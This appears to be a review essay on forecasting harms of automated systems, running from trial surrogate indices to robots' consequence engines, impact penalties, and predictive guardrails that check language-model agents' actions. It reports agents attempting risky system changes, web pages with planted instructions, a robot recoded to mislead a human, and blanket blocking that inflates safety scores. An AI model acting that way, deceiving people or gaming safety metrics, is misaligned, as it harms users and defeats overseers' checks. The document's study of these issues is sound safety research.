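Suppose a lender randomly approves half of the small businesses near its cutoff and wants to know the effect on owners' incomes in five years, but has only one year of data. Older records show that owners whose businesses were still open after a year earned 40,000 euros on average in the fifth year, and those whose businesses had closed earned 25,000. In the trial, 80% of the funded businesses and 70% of the refused ones are open after a year. The predicted average income is 0.8 × 40,000 + 0.2 × 25,000 = 37,000 for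 funded owners and 35,500 for refused ones, so the estimated effect of a loan is 1,500 euros. In general, if $S$ stands for the early measures and $X$ for features recorded before the trial, the evaluator uses the older records to fit

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,X=x]$$

and then compares the average of $\mu(S,X)$ in the two groups of the trial.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions needed to estimate a loan's effect on later income from early measures. The trial must assign loans at random, or at least in a way unrelated to the outcomes after accounting for the recorded features. The relationship between early measures and later income must be the same in the older records as in the trial, so records from a boom could mislead a lender in a recession. The most demanding assumption, called surrogacy, is that knowing who got a loan would not improve a prediction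 of later income already based on the early measures and recorded features.

Surrogacy would fail in the example if loan repayments reduced every funded owner's fifth-year income by 2,000 euros without affecting which businesses were open after one year. The true effect would then be a loss of 500 euros, while the index would still show a gain of 1,500. The payday loans that Gathergood and colleagues studied are a real example of this danger, because their harm appeared only later. An index based on missed payments in the first two months could easily have predicted a benefit. Including how much people owed might have helped, since more early measures can capture more of the ways a loan affects later life.

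Hidden causes can also bias the estimate. Owners with wealthy families, for example, may be more likely both to keep a business open and to earn well later. If keeping the business open is responsible for only 5,000 of the 15,000-euro gap in income, the loan's effect is 500 euros, a third of the estimate. Randomising the loans doesn't solve this, because it doesn't randomise which businesses stay open. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes can even give the estimate the wrong sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a change to an online service could increase people's use of it in the short term but make them more likely to leave eventually.

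The index can also work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's estimates with the revenue a business received over 18 months. After the first month, the two were indistinguishable. A rule for choosing which customers to target did well when it was based on the index, but a rule based directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

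Many companies use cruder methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", in which a company treats the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-run effect on the same measure. A company can test any of these methods by waiting for the long-run outcomes of a few trials. But a method's success in predicting revenue gives little reason to trust an index for a different outcome, such as a child's safety.

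### Harms too rare, too late or outside the trial

Even large trials can miss rare harms. If AI advice killed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 63% chance of no such death among the 4,693 patients in the AI group of the Kenyan analysis. At the same rate, a system that advised on a million patients would kill about 100. The trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions in total, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. They acknowledge that 14 days may have been too short to see all the effects of better care.

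Other effects fall on people outside the trial or in the comparison group. If a lender funds one bakery in a town, the owner may earn more partly by taking customers from other bakeries, so funding every bakery would bring a smaller gain than the trial suggests. Applicants who get jobs after an AI interview may take places that others would have filled. In Colorado, the same teams handled families with and without scores. Anything they learned from the tool could have improved their decisions about families without scores, which would make the tool look less useful than it was. Randomising whole towns or agencies would capture more of these effects, but many would have to take part.

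Ethics and law restrict what a trial can compare. It would be hard to justify randomly refusing a treatment that doctors believe works, or randomly giving payday loans to people whom the lender expects to fall into debt. Randomising access to automated advice is easier to defend, because a person still makes each decision and nobody yet knows whether the advice helps. However, such a trial provides only indirect evidence about a system that acts alone.

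Results can also arrive after the decision they were meant to inform. Dane County began providing the PSA in all eligible cases in January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The final report, which found no benefit, came out four years later.

Developers update software faster than trials can test it. The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its AI, which the manufacturer has since updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening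 had missed, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore seems better at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding, but there is no sign that it would prevent more interval cancers.

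## Robots and learning agents that forecast the effects of their own actions

A randomised trial exposes people to a system before anyone knows what it will do to them. A machine may avoid some of this harm by simulating each possible action in a world model and carrying out only the one with the best predicted outcome. Engineers have programmed some of these world models by hand and had machines learn others from data.

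### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a hand-programmed version called a consequence engine. It contains a simulator of the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. A tracking system supplies everyone's current position and direction. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next, scores how dangerous the result would be for the robot and for any human, and passes the scores to a rule that picks or vetoes actions. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can also work without it.

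In the paper's example, a robot and a woman are both heading towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before she reaches the hole |
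| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule picks an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the robot goes right and bumps into her. A robot that considered only its own safety would stand still or go left, and she would fall.

The team tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the consequence engine and another stood in for the human. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software, and the "human" robot could not detect it. Every half second, the engine simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. Because there were so many moves to compare, the team replaced the values 0, 4 and 10 with a formula that favoured moves towards the robot's destination and, more strongly, moves towards a human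 in danger.

The robot avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. When a second robot, standing in for a human, was heading for the hole, the first robot intercepted it in every run, and the "human" turned away from danger because of its own collision avoidance. The team then put two "humans" in danger at once, at equal distances from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

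The 14 failures came from the robot changing its choice of whom to rescue, not from faulty forecasts. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, writes that there was clearly time to rescue one. Videos showed the robot starting towards one "human", turning towards the other and reaching neither in time. The engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its last choice. Each restart corrected errors caused by the simulator's assumption that humans move in perfectly straight lines, but it also allowed the robot to abandon a rescue it had begun. Most runs succeeded only because small differences in starting time and position made the engine detect one danger before the other. The team could have added a tie-breaking rule but did not, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

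Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, built a version for NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 cm tall. The robot inferred which of two tables the "human" was walking to from the direction of its gaze. It then simulated going to either table or to points where it could block the human's path. One table was marked as dangerous. If the human would end up $d$ metres from that table, the robot calculated

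$$\text{safety}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}.$$

A value above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of about 36 cm, counted as safe. Above this threshold, the robot compared options by its own safety and by whether it was obeying the human's orders. At 0.75 or below, it considered only the human's safety.

The robot ran the same program throughout four experiments. It kept away from the dangerous table when it had no orders, went there when ordered to, approached it to block the human's path, and delayed carrying out an order until it had stopped the human. The paper plots five trials of an experiment. This robot changed course only if another option scored at least 0.2 higher. That rule might have reduced the e-puck's dithering, but none of the experiments put two people in danger.

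### Proving that the rule works

A few dozen trials cannot cover every situation a robot might meet. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore tried model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system and checks whether any violates a stated property. Model checking needs a finite number of situations, so they rewrote the engine for a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. Two humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

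The team proved that the robot always reached its destination, but they could not prove that nobody fell into the hole. The first human never fell in, while the second did with probability 0.71875. The robot always moved first to a far corner because that was the safe square nearest its destination, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. The team did prove that if the robot detected that a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall in.

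They also tested the engine independently of any particular environment, by giving it four unnamed actions with every possible combination of outcomes. It never selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole unless it predicted the same for every other action. This proves that the rule follows the intended priorities given the forecasts, but it is not evidence that the forecasts are right.

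In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied the approach to a humanoid robot. They put the decision rule in a separate module that ranks options by explicit priorities, and had the robot log each option, its scores and the reasoning behind the choice. An investigator could use the log to tell a bad forecast from a bad rule. The team then checked the module's program against the possible combinations of inputs. They write that in an unpredictable world one "cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", only that it acts for the right reasons.

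### What the designer still had to supply

These robots could forecast where everyone would end up, but their designers had to specify which outcomes were bad and how bad. The e-puck's engine avoided the hole because the team had entered the hole's position. If someone had dug a second hole without updating the world model, the engine would have scored moving into it as safe. The designers of the first humanoid also supplied its model of people. In that model, people walk straight to their goal, stop within half a metre of the robot, are less safe the nearer they are to the dangerous table, and prefer robots to follow their orders.

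Designers also choose how far ahead a robot forecasts. Dennis and colleagues note that their engine simulates one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move will lead to a position where every later move is harmful. Their language for setting priorities also ranks people's outcomes strictly above the robot's, so it can't express a rule that lets a robot stand slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction.

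A list of outcomes and scores is manageable for one hole in a small arena, but a designer with limited awareness would leave some outcomes off the list for a home or a hospital.

### Penalising impact instead of listing harms

An impact penalty discourages an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires, so the designer does not have to list every possible harm. The best-known version is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). "Attainable utility" means how well the agent could achieve a goal if it tried. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not have to pursue, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them.

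Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best value the agent could attain for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. With $n$ auxiliary goals, the average change is

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The agent subtracts $\lambda$ times this penalty from its reward for the task, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is.

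Suppose a robot moves on a grid with two rows of three squares. It starts at the top left, earns 1 point for reaching the top right, and loses 0.05 points for each move. A vase of flowers stands in the top middle square and breaks if the robot drives over it. The two auxiliary goals are to reach a charger at the bottom left and to water the flowers, which the robot can do from the bottom middle if the vase is intact. The attainable value of each goal is 0.99 to the power of the number of moves still needed, or 0 if the goal has become impossible.

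| First move | Charger | Flowers | Average change from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Right, over the vase | 0.98 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Down | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two-move route across the vase has a total penalty of about 0.50, and the four-move detour about 0.04. Without a penalty, the robot would break the vase, because the short route earns 0.90 and the detour 0.80. The detour becomes better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.22. If $\lambda$ is above about 20, the robot does best by never moving.

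The designer did not have to assign a value to the vase, but one of the auxiliary goals did depend on it. With the charger as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty is 0.02 for the short route and 0.04 for the detour, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. Turner and his co-authors found that even randomly generated goals made agents more cautious in small grid worlds. For example, their agent avoided pushing a box irretrievably into a corner. Such a move rules out many future states, so it is likely to affect some of the random goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. A single random goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects with a modest loss of performance on its task.

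The formula deliberately penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more afterwards, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. However, this also gives the agent a reason to avoid large improvements. The penalty also measures only what the agent itself can achieve. Refusing the baker's loan hardly changes what a lending system could do next, so the penalty could be close to zero while her income falls.

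### Compared with what?

Impact penalties also depend on a baseline, just as the definition of harm by Richens, Beard and Thompson depends on a default action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), explain why two obvious baselines fail. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause, such as a person eating a meal. If the penalty compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. For example, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted.

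Attainable utility preservation avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing can be harmful. If a car is approaching a bend, doing nothing means crashing, so steering counts as a large impact. The comparison can also miss delayed effects. Suppose a robot opens a door to leave a house, and wind through the open door will later blow over a vase. Once the door is open, it stays open if the robot does nothing, so closing it does not reduce the penalty.

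A designer can choose a safer default for the car, such as braking gently. For the door, the agent can simulate what would happen later if it opened the door and then did nothing, and compare that with never opening it. The broken vase would then count against opening the door, though the agent would still get no credit for closing the door afterwards. These fixes require the designer to know which default is safe and the agent to have a world model that covers wind and vases.

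### Learning the effects of actions

Few settings are simple enough for a designer to program the world model by hand. A system that learns one from data has to predict indirect effects, such as a change to a database that breaks a service two steps later. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested whether learned models predict such effects better when their structure represents causes. The causal model had a small neural network for each variable, which used only the variables that the model had identified as direct causes. An action set a variable to a given value, and its effects then spread along the causal links. Three comparison models each used a single general-purpose network to predict the whole next state.

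The tests used seven synthetic environments, five with 10 variables and two with 20, so Madapathi could calculate the true consequences of every action. In each episode, a planner simulated six candidate actions for three steps each. It discarded any that would push a chosen "safety" variable past a limit, then picked the remaining action with the best forecast for a separate goal. If none seemed safe, it took no action, which was the right response in a quarter of episodes.

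Some environments were harder than others, so the study measured excess safety violations on a common scale. If $v$ is the planner's rate of unsafe choices, the score is

$$\frac{v-v_{\text{oracle}}}{v_{\text{no model}}-v_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

The "oracle" planner used the true rules of the environment, and the "no model" planner assumed that actions change nothing. If the oracle planner made unsafe choices in 10% of episodes and the "no model" planner did so in 30%, a score of 0.25 would mean unsafe choices in 15% of episodes, a quarter of the way from the oracle's rate to the other planner's. The table gives average scores, where lower is better.

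| Environment and action | Causal model | Best rival | Causal model with learned factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 20 variables, action sets two | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 could easily be chance, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired comparisons. The evidence is stronger for actions that set two variables at once, which were not in any model's training data. For these actions, the causal model beat the best rival in 13 of 15 pairs with 10 variables. It also did better with 20 variables, but those results come from only two environments. The causal model had a lower three-step prediction error in all 396 comparisons, so a more accurate forecast did not always lead to a safer choice.

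Madapathi's planner gave the best rival systems the exact variables an action sets and their new values, so they had to predict only the later effects. This information improved every rival, so a designer who knows what an action directly changes can make a forecasting system safer without a causal model.

The last column shows the results when the causal model learned its own variables, or "latent factors", from the observations. For example, an action on the third observed variable was applied to the third latent factor, but nothing in training ensured that the two corresponded. The model could still predict one step ahead for familiar actions, but its errors grew over several steps. This problem could also affect the many real systems that observe images or text instead of a list of variables.

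The paper also withdraws an earlier claim that the causal model had reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Madapathi reran the original code and found that the causal model had learned no causal links at all. The original test did not reveal this because every action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so a planner did not need to forecast indirect effects. The unsafe values also lay outside the training range. When Madapathi moved them into that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%, which showed that its main difficulty had been with unfamiliar numbers rather than with causes.

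Even in the new study, a causal model given the true links scored 0.24 with 10 variables and 0.34 with 20. The remaining errors came from noisy observations and imperfectly learned effects. The planner relied on a single forecast for each action, whereas a cautious bound on harm, like that of Bengio and colleagues, would allow for errors in the forecast. The environments also suited the causal model unusually well because they followed the same kind of rules it assumes. The study did not test language models, which can also forecast the effects of their actions.

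### Why capable agents must contain a world model

Many agents learn which actions work without a separate forecasting component. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that such an agent must still have learned how its environment behaves if it can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that nothing is hidden from the agent, and that every state can be reached from every other.

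Suppose that, for every goal made up of at most $n$ successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. An outsider who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

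In the proof, an outsider offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with an unknown probability. The outsider asks the robot to try the door 100 times. The robot succeeds if it first presses a red button and the door then opens at most 30 times, or if it first presses a blue button and the door opens more than 30 times. A capable robot presses the button for the likelier result. The outsider repeats the test with other numbers in place of 30. If the robot switches from blue to red at around 40, the outsider can infer that the door opens on about 40% of pushes. The robot could not choose well across all these bets unless its behaviour reflected that probability.

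For $P=0.5$, $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11, and this bound shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. The bound is less informative for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 times, the same agent's estimate could be wrong by up to 0.0067, nearly seven times the true probability. The theorem therefore allows a very capable agent to have a world model in which that accident never happens.

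The theorem does not cover agents whose goals are all one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities. They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model's average error was still low and fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals.

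*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. For these agents, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that need only do half as well as the best could toss a coin at every bet and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each offering only two alternative sequences of sub-goals, are enough for agents that do not randomise.

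Cifuentes points out that, oddly, an agent in the extension to hidden states can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could act optimally without knowing the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

### Having a world model is not the same as using it to avoid harm

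Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves a world model exists in an agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even an agent that plans with its model will use it to pursue whatever goals it has. The goals in the theorem specify states to reach and need not include avoiding damage along the way. A robot could therefore accurately estimate the chance of breaking a vase and still drive over it.

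An outside evaluator might make better use of the model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting it from a capable agent and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The evaluator would still have to decide which predicted states count as harm.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, set up a game with two humanoid robots, one standing in for a human, and two buttons on the floor. Pressing the correct button earned a reward, and pressing the wrong one earned a penalty. Only the assistant robot knew which button was correct. It predicted which button the "human" was approaching and simulated five options: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button.

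When the assistant scored options by the human's reward, it pointed to the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. The researchers changed a single line of the scoring code so that only the assistant's own reward counted, and it went to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking the human's way. When they changed the line again to favour the human's losses, the assistant pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing. The code that predicted consequences was the same in all three versions.

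## Language-model agents that simulate an action before taking it

Engineers could program a simulator for an e-puck because its world contained one hole and a few moving robots. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, trained to predict the next piece of text, chooses actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. It can act in far more ways than an e-puck. Madapathi notes that most such agents have no component for predicting what an action will lead to, and that recent ones add one by asking a language model to imagine the outcome. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) calls this component a language world model, which predicts the agent's next observation as text. For a typed command, it predicts the text that the computer would print in reply.

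### Checking one action before it happens

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, give the example of an agent that has to publish a summary report. The rules forbid releasing personal identifiers, but the draft still contains some. A predictive check works like this:

1. The agent proposes to publish the draft. Nothing happens yet.
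2. A world model predicts the next state, in which anyone can read the identifiers, and any later risks, such as copies that nobody can recall.
3. The check compares these predictions with the rules. It blocks the action and advises the agent to remove the identifiers.
4. The agent proposes to publish a redacted version. The check treats this as a new action and makes a new prediction. If it finds no violation, the agent publishes.

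This loop is much like the one in the consequence engine, but it uses descriptions instead of positions. A simpler check might also have caught this mistake, because the identifiers are visible in the draft. Prediction should help most when an action looks harmless and the damage comes later.

### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent was setting up a software project that needed a different version of the Python programming language. The agent tried to change the computer's main copy of Python instead of creating a separate one for the project. The change would have made the project run, but other parts of the system relied on the old version, and repairing them could have meant reinstalling the system. A guard that judges only the present action would probably have approved the change.

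SafePred has a language model turn safety documents into a list of rules, then adds a general rule that every action must serve the task. At each step, a language model acting as the world model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the recent steps and the agent's plan. It writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen, and a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance or obstruct the task and whether anyone could undo the action. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because errors would build up with each step.

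The world model then lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score. The agent may take action $a$ only if its score $r(a)$ is no higher than a limit $\tau$. Otherwise the agent gets written advice, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts. In one test, an agent running a script was about to enter the word "password" as the administrator's password. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or shared code. After receiving the advice, the agent stopped and waited for a person to type the real password.

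Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm, which consists of desktop tasks, and WASP, which consists of web tasks in which some pages contain planted instructions that the agent should ignore. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the actions and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max predicted their consequences. HarmonyGuard, the main competing method, judges actions without making such predictions.

| | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
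|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The paper's best-known result is SafePred's 21.4-point lead over HarmonyGuard in completing WASP tasks. But Chen and colleagues classify every risk in WASP as immediate, so this result is not evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm.

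Chen and colleagues class only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them in all 44 when given a general instruction to be safe, but then completed only one task. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of the 44 with SafePred, which cannot be right because 35% of 44 is not a whole number. It gives the same figure for all 100 OS-Harm tasks, and the results for the other 56 imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44, compared with 10 without a guard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and don't represent delayed or cumulative harm.

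Two later systems change parts of this design. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to predict and to judge. Training rewards the model's predictions for matching what happened next and for helping it reach the right verdict. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model's written predictions with a small network that keeps a running numerical summary of the agent's behaviour. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

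Lin and colleagues also re-tested SafePred on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which danger builds up over several steps. SafePred caught 37% of unsafe runs, raised false alarms on 44% of safe ones and took 7.7 seconds per check. DreamGuard caught 96% and raised false alarms on 4%, but it had been trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, which it had not been trained on, DreamGuard caught 77% and raised false alarms on 29%.

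### Optional advice and binding checks

A guarded agent may do better for reasons unrelated to the quality of the predictions. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared three arrangements. With no prediction, the agent acted on its own judgement. With optional advice, it could consult or ignore a world model. With a binding check, the world model assessed each eligible action, and the agent had to revise any action that the check blocked.

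Each of four language models served as both the agent and its own world model. The tests used two simulated environments, HarnessAudit for digital office work and IS-Bench for household chores. The table gives the HarnessAudit results, with safety and completion each scored from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent uses tools, files or information beyond its permissions. The completion score includes credit for partly finished tasks.

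| Model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional advice | Safety: binding check | Completion: no prediction | Completion: optional advice | Completion: binding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

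Binding checks raised the safety score of all four models. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.78 points of safety but lost 4.66 points of completion, and GLM had a larger gain in safety and a larger loss in completion. Qwen had the best trade-off, gaining 8.3 points of safety and losing 1.2 points of completion. Optional advice lowered safety for two models and raised it slightly for the other two. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because three separate baselines for Qwen without prediction scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8.

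The household results were less favourable. With a binding check, the share of runs in which Gemini both completed the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20% to 33%, but it fell for the other three models, most sharply for GLM (from 28% to 21%).

A model that checks its own actions may repeat its own mistakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model's value as an evaluator depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. Zhao and colleagues tried two other world models with Qwen as the agent. Binding checks still improved safety, but by only 2.7 points with Gemini's predictions and 3.7 with a DeepSeek model's, so independence alone was not enough to produce better results.

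Checking is also expensive, because developers usually pay for each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model processes. Binding checks raised average use on digital tasks from about 135,000 tokens to 850,000, a 6.3-fold increase, and roughly tripled it on household tasks. *CASEL* (2026) proposes checking actions more thoroughly when their errors would do more harm. A search and an irreversible bank transfer may each have a 20% chance of error, but the agent can repeat the search. This approach would save tokens, but a person or system must first recognise which actions could do serious harm, and the Python upgrade did not appear to be one of them.

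### High accuracy can hide missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using recordings of earlier runs. They gave seven models the start of a run and a proposed action, and had them predict whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The prediction horizon was up to six actions on digital tasks and three on household tasks. In an illustrative run, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes it with personal identifiers and then acknowledges the result. Only publishing the summary breaks a rule, so a model predicting from the first action has to look two actions ahead.

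Overall accuracy was often high because most actions were harmless. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a world model flags three of them and nothing else. Its accuracy is 93%, but its recall (the share of risky actions it catches) is only 30%. Zhao and colleagues found good accuracy but poor recall in several models. Recall often fell further beyond the first action, though not for every model or at every step. Some models with lower overall accuracy caught risks more consistently.

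Part of this decline may reflect the difficulty of predicting the agent rather than the environment. A warning about the third action requires predicting the agent's second and third actions, and the recording contains only one of the many ways the run could have continued. Giving the world model the full rules for the task sometimes improved recall.

### Safer scores from reversed predictions

Zhao and colleagues altered the content of the predictions during binding checks to find out whether agents used it. In the most drastic test, they reversed every prediction, so that safe actions looked risky and vice versa. This reversal changed both the advice to the agent and the decision to allow or block the action.

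Reversing the predictions raised Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 90.1 but lowered its completion score from 82.4 to 13.7. With reversed predictions, Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion, and GLM scored 87.4 and 19.8. If foresight had produced the safety gains, reversing the predictions should have eliminated them.

The likely explanation is that the agents got very little done. Most steps in a task are harmless, so a reversed check blocks most of them. In the publishing example, it would allow the agent to release the identifiers but stop it from opening the report, so the agent would never get far enough to publish anything. An agent that did nothing would break no rules, so indiscriminate caution can produce a high safety score without any knowledge of consequences.

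Another test replaced the written explanations with irrelevant text, such as a remark about folders in the workspace. Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion score fell to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that safety gains can persist without faithful use of the predictions. But the check still had the original verdict on each action, so it could block whatever the world model had judged risky, even though the agent didn't learn why. The result suggests that Qwen needed the explanations more to finish its work than to stay safe, but not that the underlying predictions were useless. The same change lowered both of Gemini's scores.

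The team also tried replacing predictions with actual results. Before the agent took an eligible action, the system ran it in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's scores were slightly lower than with ordinary predictions. Even accurate information about one action doesn't show what a sequence of later actions will do.

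### Agents that seldom ask and often misread

Prediction may fail to help an agent because the predictions are bad or because the agent uses them badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, ruled out bad predictions by giving agents an exact copy of their environment in which to try actions. They gave four kinds of task, including robot manipulation and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, to nine models that can interpret images.

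Access to this perfect simulator lowered average success by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by one or two points, and one model stayed the same. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average success on every task. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, perhaps partly because they simulated more when a task was hard.

The share of these tasks in which a model used the simulator ranged from 7% to 99.6%. On questions about pictures, where the agents could use a video generator to show an imagined scene, five of the nine models did so in fewer than 1% of cases. When advice was optional, newer models in the study by Zhao and colleagues also consulted the world model in only 25% to 47% of digital runs and at most 16% of household runs. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it on household tasks.

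Agents also misread the simulations' predictions. Qian and colleagues found that agents often used a simulation to confirm a guess. If the guess was wrong, the video generator could produce a plausible scene that matched it, reinforcing the error. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them. In one run that Zhao and colleagues traced, an agent had prepared an official filing and asked for a prediction. The predicted risk was zero, so the agent submitted the filing unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of the access rules.

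In a household run that failed differently, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip, which was impossible in this simulation. The agent then proposed pouring again. The world model identified the still-live strip as a hazard but put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the check allowed the action. The run failed its safety check even though the agent had followed the advice.

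Something similar happens without an outside world model. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents moving around simple grids described in text. They used the models' answers and internal activity to estimate what the models had represented about their situation. This information was often more reliable than the agents' actions, so some failures occurred because the agents had the information but didn't turn it into the right action.

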